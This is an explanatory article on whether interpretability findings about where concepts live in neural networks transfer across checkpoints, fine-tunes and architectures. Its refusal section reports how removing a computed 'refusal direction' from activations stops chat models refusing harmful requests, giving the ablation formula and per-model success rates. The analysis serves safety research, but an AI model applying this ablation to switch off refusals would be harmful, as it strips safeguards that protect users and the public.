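# How findings about where concepts live transfer across model architectures and versions

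## What does it mean to find where a concept lives, and for that finding to transfer?

Interpretability research explains a trained neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. One of its standard experiments is localization, in which a researcher picks a concept and looks for the part of the network that carries or controls it. The concept might be the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the painting style of Van Gogh, or a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The part may be a single neuron, a layer, a block of layers, or a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. Researchers have used such findings to edit facts a model has learned, remove an artist's style from an image generator, and build detectors for untruthful answers.

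Most localizations come from one model or a few, but developers keep training models further, releasing larger versions and switching to new designs. If the concept is somewhere else in the new model, a safeguard that monitors or edits the old location may stop working without any outward sign. This is why it matters whether findings transfer. However, "transfer" can refer to several different claims, and the same experiment can confirm one and refute another.

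### The parts of a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B). Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to what was already there, so that at every token

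new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers at any point along the way, for a given input, are the model's activations.

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. One set of a neuron's weights determines how strongly it responds to the incoming vector, and the other is a vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to that response. Layers and neurons are numbered, so a localization can give an exact address. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) locates the concept of Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 2, neuron 10941.

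The layer number in that address is more informative than the neuron number. Layers run in a fixed order, so we can infer from "layer 2" that the computation happens early. The neuron number is arbitrary, because shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, would leave the model's output exactly the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) makes the same point about attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention component: even if two models share an architecture and training data, there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in both. Directions don't carry over directly either. The axes of separately trained models' activation spaces have no fixed relation to each other, so a vector copied from one model to another without conversion is generally meaningless.

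### Facts in BERT and GPT-2

Two papers shaped how researchers now ask where a language model stores its facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied a version of BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with 12 layers and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored every neuron by its contribution to the right answer. To calculate each score, they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its usual value in 20 steps, measured how sensitive the answer's probability was to that neuron at each step, and added up the results. They kept only the neurons that scored high on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to filter out neurons that respond to the wording.

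About four neurons per fact remained, most of them in the topmost layers. For Ireland and Dublin, they were neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen for high activity alone made almost no difference (a 1.5% fall when set to zero). The small number of neurons is somewhat suspect, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average lay between two and five. The suppression result is stronger evidence, because it tests whether the highly ranked neurons affect the answer.

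*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied this question in GPT-2 XL and introduced causal tracing of facts, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". A restored run uses the same noise but puts back the clean activation at one token and one layer, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run measures how much that location matters. Causal tracing shows that the information at a location is enough to partly restore the answer.

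Across 1,000 facts, noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. At that token, the MLPs accounted for 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Restoring the MLP output of one layer had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, a fifth of the network, which locates the effect only coarsely. As further evidence, they rewrote one MLP weight matrix to change a fact, for example so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. These edits generalized best in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18.

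In the same paper, Meng and colleagues ran an early test of transfer by repeating the trace on two smaller GPT-2 models, GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers). MLPs at the last token of the subject mattered in all of them. The effect peaked at different layers in different models, and attention in the first layers seemed to play a larger part in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

Later work qualified both papers. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) called the idea that MLP weights store facts an oversimplification at best. Using the neuron-ranking method of Dai and colleagues, they found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", a distinction of grammar rather than knowledge. They also pointed out that one of the two earlier papers places facts in the upper layers and the other in the middle. The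 two teams had looked at different tokens, the blank in one and the subject's name in the other, which may explain some of this difference. Others found that the place causal tracing picks out is not reliably the best place to edit. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention contributes more to recalling facts than the MLPs do.

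### The parts of an image generator

Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture remains. A text encoder, a separate language model, turns the prompt into vectors. A second network uses those vectors to estimate what noise to remove at each step. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, this second network is a U-Net, which shrinks its representation of the image and then enlarges it again. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) count 70 layers of three types in this U-Net in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Residual layers and self-attention layers work on the image alone, and the prompt comes in through the cross-attention layers. *Localized Text-to-Image Generation for Free via Cross Attention Control* (2023) explains that the cross-attention layers compute how much weight each token of the prompt should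 have for each patch of the image.

Newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of attention-based blocks much like those of a language model. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways the prompt can enter such a network. PixArt-α keeps cross-attention, while FLUX gives the prompt its own stream and updates it alongside the image. In the double-stream blocks of FLUX.1, the two streams interact only in a joint attention layer (see the diagram in *DifFRACT*, 2026). A location such as "cross-attention layer 8" therefore has no counterpart in FLUX, so we cannot ask whether the concept is still there.

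Basu and colleagues applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion by blurring the words "Van Gogh", restoring one layer at every step, and checking whether the image matched its caption again. A simpler method swaps the prompt at a few layers. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) fed most cross-attention layers a prompt for an object in the style of a named artist, and fed a small group of adjacent layers the same prompt without the artist's name. They moved this group along the network until the style disappeared from the picture. Swapping establishes that the style reaches the image through those layers, but not whether they also store what the style looks like. Zarei and colleagues had to adapt the procedure for FLUX. They ran the model on both prompts and, at the chosen blocks, overwrote the text stream of one run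 with that of the other.

### Reading a concept and controlling it

A concept is easy to locate if a single neuron represents it, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a model may need many neurons together to represent one concept. Researchers therefore also look for directions in the model's activations. The easiest way to find one is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations over inputs that don't show the concept from the average over inputs that do. This shows only that the two groups differ, on average, along that direction. To test whether the direction affects the model's output, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it runs. The inputs need not be text. *Line of Sight* (2025) uses pictures of different classes as the two groups and tests whether steering makes a captioning model describe a picture of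 one class as though it showed the other.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a concept from activations. A good score shows that the information is present in a usable form. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, with the aim that each feature stands for one concept. Researchers still need to test what these features mean and whether they influence the model's behavior. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore treats locating and steering as separate stages, and notes that researchers often follow up a probe with an intervention to check that the model needs the information the probe found.

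A probe can decode a concept from features that have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to break down a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe could decode how expert the model's audience was,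 but steering along the probe's direction failed to change what the model wrote.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of why this happens. They measured a concept by the total probability that a model assigns to the words expressing it, and showed that for a small push along a direction

change in that probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

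Capacity is how much the output reacts to movement along the direction. Responsiveness depends on the context. If the concept's words are nearly impossible or already nearly certain at this point in the text, a push has little effect. Alignment is the correlation between the words that the push favours and the words that express the concept. It can be negative, in which case the supposed direction for a concept suppresses it. Across four model families and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. All three vary with the preceding text, and capacity and alignment also depend on the later layers, so none is a property of the direction alone. A direction could therefore be converted perfectly for a second model and still have no effect there.

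### Five claims

Somebody who reports that a localization transfers may be claiming any of the following.

1. *Same address*: the concept has the same layer number and neuron number in both models.
2. *Same relative depth*: it sits the same fraction of the way through the layers, for instance a third of the way up.
3. *Same method*: the procedure that found a place in one model also finds a place in the other, wherever that may be.
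4. *Same direction after conversion*: an alignment map, which is a function fitted on both models' activations for shared inputs, turns the first model's direction into the second model's.
5. *Same effect*: the intervention that changed the first model's behaviour changes the second model's in the same way and by a similar amount.

This list draws partly on Trott, who describes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond. One is position, which Trott divides into absolute and relative, as the claims about address and depth do. Another is function, which is probably the only correspondence Trott thinks is strictly necessary for calling two mechanisms the same. Trott also considers when in training a mechanism appears and how it connects to other components, which matters more for explaining a model than for reusing a tool built on one.

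The same-method claim is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a ranking of neurons has a top entry in any model and for any concept. Finding a neuron this way is meaningless unless the neuron also passes a causal test.

A method for locating a concept can transfer between models even when the location does not. In a hypothetical example, models A and B both write rhyming verse on request. A has 24 layers and B has 40. In A, the top-ranked neuron is neuron 310 of layer 6, and switching it off cuts the share of poems that rhyme from 80% to 10%. In B, neuron 310 of layer 6 responds to dates, so the address has not transferred. Layer 6 is a quarter of the way up A, which would correspond to layer 10 in B, but B's top-ranked neuron is in layer 26, so relative depth has not transferred either. Switching that neuron off still ruins B's rhymes, so the method has transferred.

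Suppose we take the difference between A's average activations on rhymed and unrhymed text, convert it for B, and find that it is almost parallel to the direction computed from B's own activations. The direction has transferred, but its effect may not have. Adding A's direction to A while it answers a question about tax could make it answer in couplets, while adding the converted direction to B leaves it answering in prose, because B's later layers hardly respond to changes along that direction.

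A stronger claim can also hold when a weaker one fails. If B had spread rhyme over thousands of neurons, the ranking would have shown no single neuron worth switching off, and the same-method claim would have failed. But the converted direction might still have made B rhyme.

### Distances and controls

How surprising a successful transfer is depends on how much the two models have in common.

| Distance | Example | What the two models share |
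|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Pythia-410M at training step 1,000 and at step 143,000 | One training run |
| Fine-tune | Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-following version | Architecture, and the weights from which the fine-tuning began |
| Size | GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL | Design and training recipe, but no weights |
| Family | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | The general type of network |
| Architecture | Stable Diffusion's U-Net and FLUX | The task |
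| Modality | A language model and an image generator | Some components, such as attention |

Addresses transfer in the second row but not in the third. A fine-tuned model inherits its neurons from its parent, so neuron 10941 is still the same neuron even if its weights have changed. If a model starts from new random weights, any match in neuron numbers would be a coincidence, even if its developers use the same code and data. Trott's experiment therefore begins with what should be the easiest case for two separate training runs, using copies of the Pythia models, an open series released for research, that differ only in their random seed.

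Any test of whether a finding transfers needs a baseline, such as the effect of a random direction of the same length. Pushing a model in any direction disturbs it somewhat. Shafran and Geva found that difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, so a random direction had over half the capacity of a carefully chosen one. While the text remained fluent, both kinds mostly shifted probability among words that were already likely. A change in the output is therefore weak evidence unless it is larger than, and different in kind from, the change a random direction produces.

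Another control uses a neuron or direction that belongs to the wrong concept. Yona and colleagues rank neurons by how strongly and consistently they respond at the last token of a name across many prompts. They then replace the name in a question with "X", insert the average activation for many names at that position, and set the top neuron to its usual value for, say, Obama. A correct answer appeared among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they used a neuron for some other name. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each name, which inflates the higher figure. The control also guards against reading too much into a neuron's location. In their list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron (layer 2, number 10473), as one might expect from a method that looks at the last token of the name.

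A direction converted from another model is most informatively compared with the direction that the same recipe yields in the target model. If the target's own direction changes its behaviour and the converted one does not, the conversion failed. If neither does, the experiment shows a limit of steering in that model and is not evidence about transfer. If both do, the difference in their effects shows how much is lost by converting a direction instead of repeating the localization in the target.

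## Do locations stay the same as one language model is trained further?

After further training, an old address still refers to the same neuron or attention head, but whether the same concept is located there depends on how the training changed the weights.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, called an instruct or chat model. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers, and often continues with training on which of several answers people prefer.

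### Attention heads change jobs during pretraining

Until 2024, most research on the internals of language models looked at models only at the end of pretraining. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether such findings hold at other points in training. They looked for circuits in the Pythia models, which have 154 published checkpoints per size. A circuit is the smallest set of attention heads, MLPs and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". At each checkpoint, they ranked the connections by estimated importance and kept the fewest that still reached 80% of the full model's performance.

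The attention heads that performed these tasks changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the right name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 made the next item in a sequence more likely ("Friday" after "Thursday"), but stopped doing so towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 started. Performance on the tasks hardly changed.

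The procedure these heads carried out was more stable. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" or suppresses "John". At every checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues searched again for heads of each type and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last group, with no sharp change when individual heads swapped roles. In terms of the five claims above, the method stayed the same although the addresses changed. But the tasks were simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

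*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measured this turnover among induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. It covered three models of about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token. A head counted as an induction head if it gave at least 50 times more attention to the correct earlier token than to others. Two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit already met this threshold within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But the early and final circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29 to 0.33, meaning that about a third of all the heads that appeared in at least one of the two circuits appeared in both.

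These figures are compatible because the early circuit also contains heads that later drop out. For example, if ten heads qualified early and six at the end, with four in both groups, the early test would have found two-thirds of the final circuit, but the Jaccard similarity would be 4/12.

Xu switched off groups of the heads that had dropped out and found that those that had become detectors of repeated tokens still contributed to the task, while those that had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text, no longer did. The attention test therefore somewhat overstates the turnover. Heads can also become sinks late. In OLMo, the induction circuit had formed by 23 billion tokens, but the share of heads acting as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion. Depth was more predictable than head number, since layers 0 and 1 contained no sinks at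 any checkpoint Xu examined in any of the three models.

More training doesn't always change which heads make up a circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a model that trained for 17,600 steps on one collection of web pages and then for 8,000 steps on another. It reports that the same five induction heads passed the test at both endpoints, a Jaccard similarity of 1. The two collections were similar and the circuit had already formed before the switch, so this is an easy test of whether locations stay the same.

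For factual knowledge, the closest study is *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), which compared 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B with the final model. It traced which attention heads contributed to each prediction in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", and sorted the heads by how widely they were involved. The set of heads that contributed throughout the sentences largely matched the final model's set from early in training. Heads that contributed only to the answer for a particular fact changed much more. Even at the last checkpoint before the final model, their Jaccard similarity with the final set was only 0.2.

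This figure exaggerates how unstable the heads are, for two reasons. First, more than two-thirds of training took place between the last intermediate checkpoint, at 838 billion tokens, and the final model, at 2.7 trillion. Second, a head counted as specific to a fact only if it had no broader role, so a head that gained one was no longer counted, even if it still helped with the original fact. Hakimi and colleagues found that specialized heads did tend to move into more general roles.

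Hakimi and colleagues also found that MLPs were more stable than attention heads, which is encouraging for editing facts in MLPs. But they treated each MLP as a single unit, and each layer of OLMo-7B has only one MLP, compared with 32 attention heads. The neurons inside an MLP could change while the MLP as a whole kept its role.

### Directions settle early and then keep turning

A sparse autoencoder trained separately on each checkpoint would produce a separate dictionary each time, with no guarantee that feature 500 in one corresponds to feature 500 in another. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together. It approximates the activations at checkpoint *t* as

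sum over all features of (strength of the feature on this input) × (direction of the feature at checkpoint *t*).

A feature has the same strength at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction for it. If the direction's length is close to zero at a checkpoint, the feature is absent at that point in training.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the random initial weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens, about when Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear. Before that, the models were mostly learning how common individual tokens and pairs of tokens are. More complex features tended to form later, though the correlation was moderate (0.31).

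Most features persisted once they had formed, lasting for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is a high threshold for a feature that formed at step 1,000. Only 21 checkpoints come from that step or later, so the feature had to be present at at least 20 of them.

The directions were less stable than the features. Around step 1,000, most of them turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then rotated slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after the turn. A direction extracted at step 500 would therefore be almost useless in the finished model, while one from step 5,000 would still partly match the final direction.

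A feature can also persist while its contribution to a behavior changes. Ge and colleagues tested how Pythia-160M makes verbs agree with their subjects in phrases like "The teachers near the desk are", and found that the largest contributor shifted among three features during training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied agreement in Pythia-1B, where accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion and then stayed level until 286 billion. They estimated each feature's effect on the choice of verb at three checkpoints and divided each effect by the sum of the three.

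Most of the important features had an effect at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, as expected from the equal accuracy, but many mattered at only one. A feature for compound nouns in scientific writing had its entire effect at 4 billion tokens, and a feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, which they note doesn't guarantee causation. Still, a safety team that checks only whether a new checkpoint behaves like the old one could easily miss a change in the features behind the behaviour.

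In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for why features keep changing after performance levels off. They trained probes for 12 linguistic concepts, such as part of speech, and measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to movement along the directions each probe used. To calculate this measure, which they call concept energy, they divide the share of the error's squared gradient that lies in those directions by the share that random directions would capture, then take the logarithm. They then subtract the same quantity for a control probe trained on randomly assigned labels.

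For 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B, concept energy peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's score. For some concepts, it peaked again much later or stayed high until the end of training. Training may therefore still be affecting a concept after its probe score has levelled off. But high concept energy doesn't show that a concept's direction is moving, because the error can be sensitive to a direction that stays fixed.

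If directions rotate, researchers could try to convert the old ones. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, 2026) fitted alignment maps from earlier checkpoints to the final one in seven small models. They split an earlier checkpoint's activations into components, mapped these to the final model's components, and ran the final model on the rebuilt activations. The median loss of accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points.

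The rebuilt activations were poor copies, even though the small loss of accuracy suggests successful transfer. Their normalized error was 1.006, slightly worse than the error of 1 from using the average activation for every input. The error measure treats all directions equally, so the map may have preserved the few that matter for prediction. These models may also be able to lose a lot of information at one layer and still predict well, in which case the small loss of accuracy is weak evidence about whether old concepts carry over.

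### Facts stay in place through post-training

For someone reusing a safeguard, the step from a base model to a chat model matters more than the steps between checkpoints. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both Llama fine-tunes start from the same base model, but the SFT version is Tulu 3, from a separate project, and the instruct version is Meta's own, so the SFT model is not an intermediate stage in the instruct model's training.

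To locate facts, Du and colleagues adapted causal tracing. They paired true and false statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. They ran the model on the false statement but replaced the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the true statement. The score for that location was

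log [probability of TRUE / probability of FALSE].

They averaged the scores over 25 to 487 pairs for most of the Llama datasets. They then divided the range from the lowest to the highest average into 20 equal bins, set averages in the lower ten bins to zero, and gave those in the upper ten the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the two models' binned scores across all layers and tokens.

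For Llama, the correlation between the base and instruct models ranged from 0.981 to 0.998 on seven datasets, and the correlation between the base and SFT models ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. Mistral's correlations were similar except on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation between the base and SFT models was −0.08. The SFT model couldn't do this task and gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements, so patching couldn't locate anything meaningful.

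Binning can make the agreement look closer than it is. Suppose six locations have scaled scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0 in one model, and 1.0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0 and 0.3 in another. The correlation is 0.77. Setting scores in the lower half of the scale to zero makes the two lists identical and raises the correlation to 1, even though all four weaker locations had different scores in the two models. Binning can also exaggerate differences, since scores of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0 and 0.1. But when most locations have weak effects, as is usual in causal tracing, binning mainly hides disagreement among them. Du and colleagues give correlations only for the binned scores.

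The task also guarantees some agreement between models. Replacing the subject's activation before the first layer amounts to changing "Seattle" to "Paris" in the prompt, and replacing the last token's activation after the final layer copies the answer. Any model that can do the task will therefore have strong effects at both places. Comparing Llama with Mistral would have shown how much correlation to expect from unrelated models, but Du and colleagues compared only related ones.

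A high correlation can also hide large changes at individual locations. On statements of the form "x is smaller than y", the Llama base and instruct models' scores had a correlation of 0.98 but differed at one location by 0.5, half of the scale. I therefore think these results are good evidence that the main locations stay the same after post-training, but weak evidence about everything else.

Other results also support the idea that locations stay the same. Du and colleagues studied entropy neurons, which adjust how confident a model is without much effect on which token it ranks first. Using only the weights, they picked ten in the last layer of each model, and eight to ten of these were the same in the base model and its post-trained versions. Yona and colleagues likewise found that the neurons they had identified for people and places persisted in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B.

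A base model and its post-trained version can store facts at the same location without their activations there being interchangeable. Du and colleagues tested this by patching activations from each model into the other. Base activations almost always restored the answer in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed to restore it in the base model.

This is probably because post-training starts from the base model's weights. The later layers already respond to how the base model represents a fact, and post-training is unlikely to remove this ability. But it can train the earlier layers to represent the fact in additional ways and the later layers to use them, which the base model's later layers were never trained to do. Du and colleagues similarly conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and develops new ones, although patching doesn't show what the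 new ones consist of.

### Truthfulness carries over better than refusal

Du and colleagues next looked for directions. For truthfulness, they took the difference of means between true and false statements. They fitted this direction as a probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

A probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruct model as a probe trained on the instruct model itself. On statements about cities, the base probe classified 95.9% of Llama's instruct activations correctly, compared with 94.7% for the instruct probe. Across six datasets, the base probe's accuracy on Llama ranged from 2.3 points lower than the instruct probe's to 3.8 points higher. On Mistral, it ranged from 0.2 points lower to 4.7 points higher.

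Steering gave the same result. Du and colleagues added or subtracted the direction to flip the model's answer, and measured the resulting change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) as a share of the largest possible change. In Llama's instruct model, the base direction achieved 66% to 90% of that maximum, and the native direction achieved 62% to 88%. The two differed by at most 4 percentage points on every dataset. A developer would therefore lose almost nothing by using the base direction instead of computing a new one.

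Refusal turned out differently. Du and colleagues computed its direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then tested whether adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and whether removing it stops the model refusing harmful ones. Removal subtracts from every activation its component along the direction:

new activation = activation − (activation · *r*) *r*,

where *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The Llama results come from 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts.

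| Model | Harmless prompts refused, unsteered | Own direction added | Base direction added | Harmful prompts refused, unsteered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1% | 59% | n/a | 21% | 17% | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 3% | 68% | 27% | 85% | 4% | 13% |
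| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% | 98% | 0% | 87% |

In Llama's instruct model, adding the model's own direction caused it to refuse every harmless request. Adding the SFT direction made it refuse 98% of them, but adding the base direction made it refuse only 8%. Removing the SFT direction cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 36%, while removing the base direction barely changed it.

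The base model's refusal direction transfers to some later models and for some purposes. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction has limited use in later models. The instruct results for Llama and Gemma support this. But the base direction made the Llama SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% in the base model itself. In Qwen, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction.

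Du and colleagues call the 85% abnormal. They suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse, and that preference training may have reduced this inclination in the instruct model. But the two Llama models are separate branches that also differ in their fine-tuning data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training. Du and colleagues don't report a control with a random direction. If a random direction also made the SFT model refuse often, the 85% would mostly reflect how easily this model starts refusing, and would be little evidence that the base direction carried over.

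The removal results for the SFT model are even less informative. Removing the model's own direction left refusals at 79%, so removing the base direction may have failed because the method is limited in that model.

Prompt format may account for some of the contrast between truthfulness and refusal. In the truthfulness steering tests, all versions of Llama got the same examples and questions. In the refusal tests, Du and colleagues used the official chat formats for the SFT and instruct models and wrote their own template for the base models. They also selected the most effective layer and token for each refusal direction. In Llama, the layer was always 11, but the token was the fourth-last of the prompt in the base model, the second-last in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model. A low similarity between these directions may partly reflect the different tokens and formats. This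 can't be the whole explanation, since in Qwen and Gemma the base and chat directions came from the same layer and the last token, and adding the base direction still worked much less well.

### Many features of the base model remain readable in the chat model

Sparse autoencoders give a wider view of what post-training changes than studying one direction at a time, because the whole dictionary of directions learned from the base model can be tested at once on the chat model's activations. The usual test replaces the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text.

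Kissane and colleagues (2024) showed that sparse autoencoders trained on base models also faithfully reconstruct chat models' activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, cites this result and reports its own test on Gemma 2 9B, using the chat model's answers to 1,024 prompts. Autoencoders trained on the base model increased prediction error only slightly more than those trained on the chat model. *Gemma Scope* tentatively suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and that the new chat-specific features have less influence on the next token.

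*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, for the smaller Gemma-2-2b, reconstruction with the base dictionary added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. The dictionary therefore works nearly as well in the chat model as in the base model, but it doesn't work very well in either. Assuming the usual units, an increase of this size multiplies perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, by about 2.4. The test text was also ordinary web pages, where a chat model should differ least from its base.

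*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relies on this kind of transfer. It uses a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to analyze chat conversations in post-trained versions. This avoids training a new dictionary for each version, but a good average reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the feature a safety team needs was preserved. A feature that rarely matters for predicting the next token could change completely and hardly affect the score. Refusal might be such a feature, because most text contains no refusals.

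Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, compared fine-tuned models with each other. They gave two related models the same questions, such as mathematics problems in Arabic, and measured the activations of channels, which are single output numbers of a model's components. They selected the 1% of channels whose activations differed most between the models, and call these channels specific to the ability that the questions test.

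To test stability, Jin and colleagues compared the channels they found using two pairs of models. For Qwen2.5-7B, one pair was the mathematics and general instruct models, and the other was the coding and general instruct models. They found "significant overlap" between the channels from the two pairs, and the same in Llama-2-13B. They conclude that these channels stay in place through fine-tuning.

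Some of this overlap has a simpler explanation. Both Qwen pairs include the general instruct model, and the Llama pairs also share a model. If the shared model's activation in some channel is unusual, that channel will rank high in both comparisons. Channels with large activations in every model will also tend to show large differences, whatever the ability.

The channels were also less specific than the name implies. English mathematics shared 25% of its channels with Arabic mathematics, but 68% with English science. For Arabic, the overlap between mathematics and science was 81%. Chance overlap would be 1%. The method therefore seems to separate languages better than subjects, and the channels that stay in place across fine-tunes may reflect the language of the question more than mathematical ability.

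Jin and colleagues also ranked channels by how much their weights differed between the mathematics and general models. Only 4% to 6% of the top channels on this ranking were also among those whose activations differed most. So a developer can't tell whether an old location is still valid by checking which weights changed. Changes in earlier layers can shift a channel's activation even if its own weights have hardly changed.

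### Does it matter when a model learned a concept?

Du and colleagues attribute the contrast between truthfulness and refusal to when each develops. Knowledge and truthfulness mostly develop in pretraining, and post-training leaves them largely unchanged but substantially alters refusal. If this held generally, developers could build detectors for knowledge and truthfulness on a base model and reuse them in every later version, but would have to recompute the detectors for anything learned in post-training.

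Much of the evidence fits, including the locations of facts, the truthfulness direction and the dictionaries that work in chat models, but the division between pretraining and post-training isn't that clean. The Llama base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, and adding its own refusal direction made it refuse 59% of harmless ones, so pretraining had built at least part of the mechanism. The SFT model's direction also induced refusal almost perfectly in Meta's instruct model, although different developers had post-trained the two models on different data. This would be very surprising if post-training built refusal in an arbitrary new place each time. The shared base model may constrain where refusal can go, or the two training sets may have been similar enough to produce similar directions.

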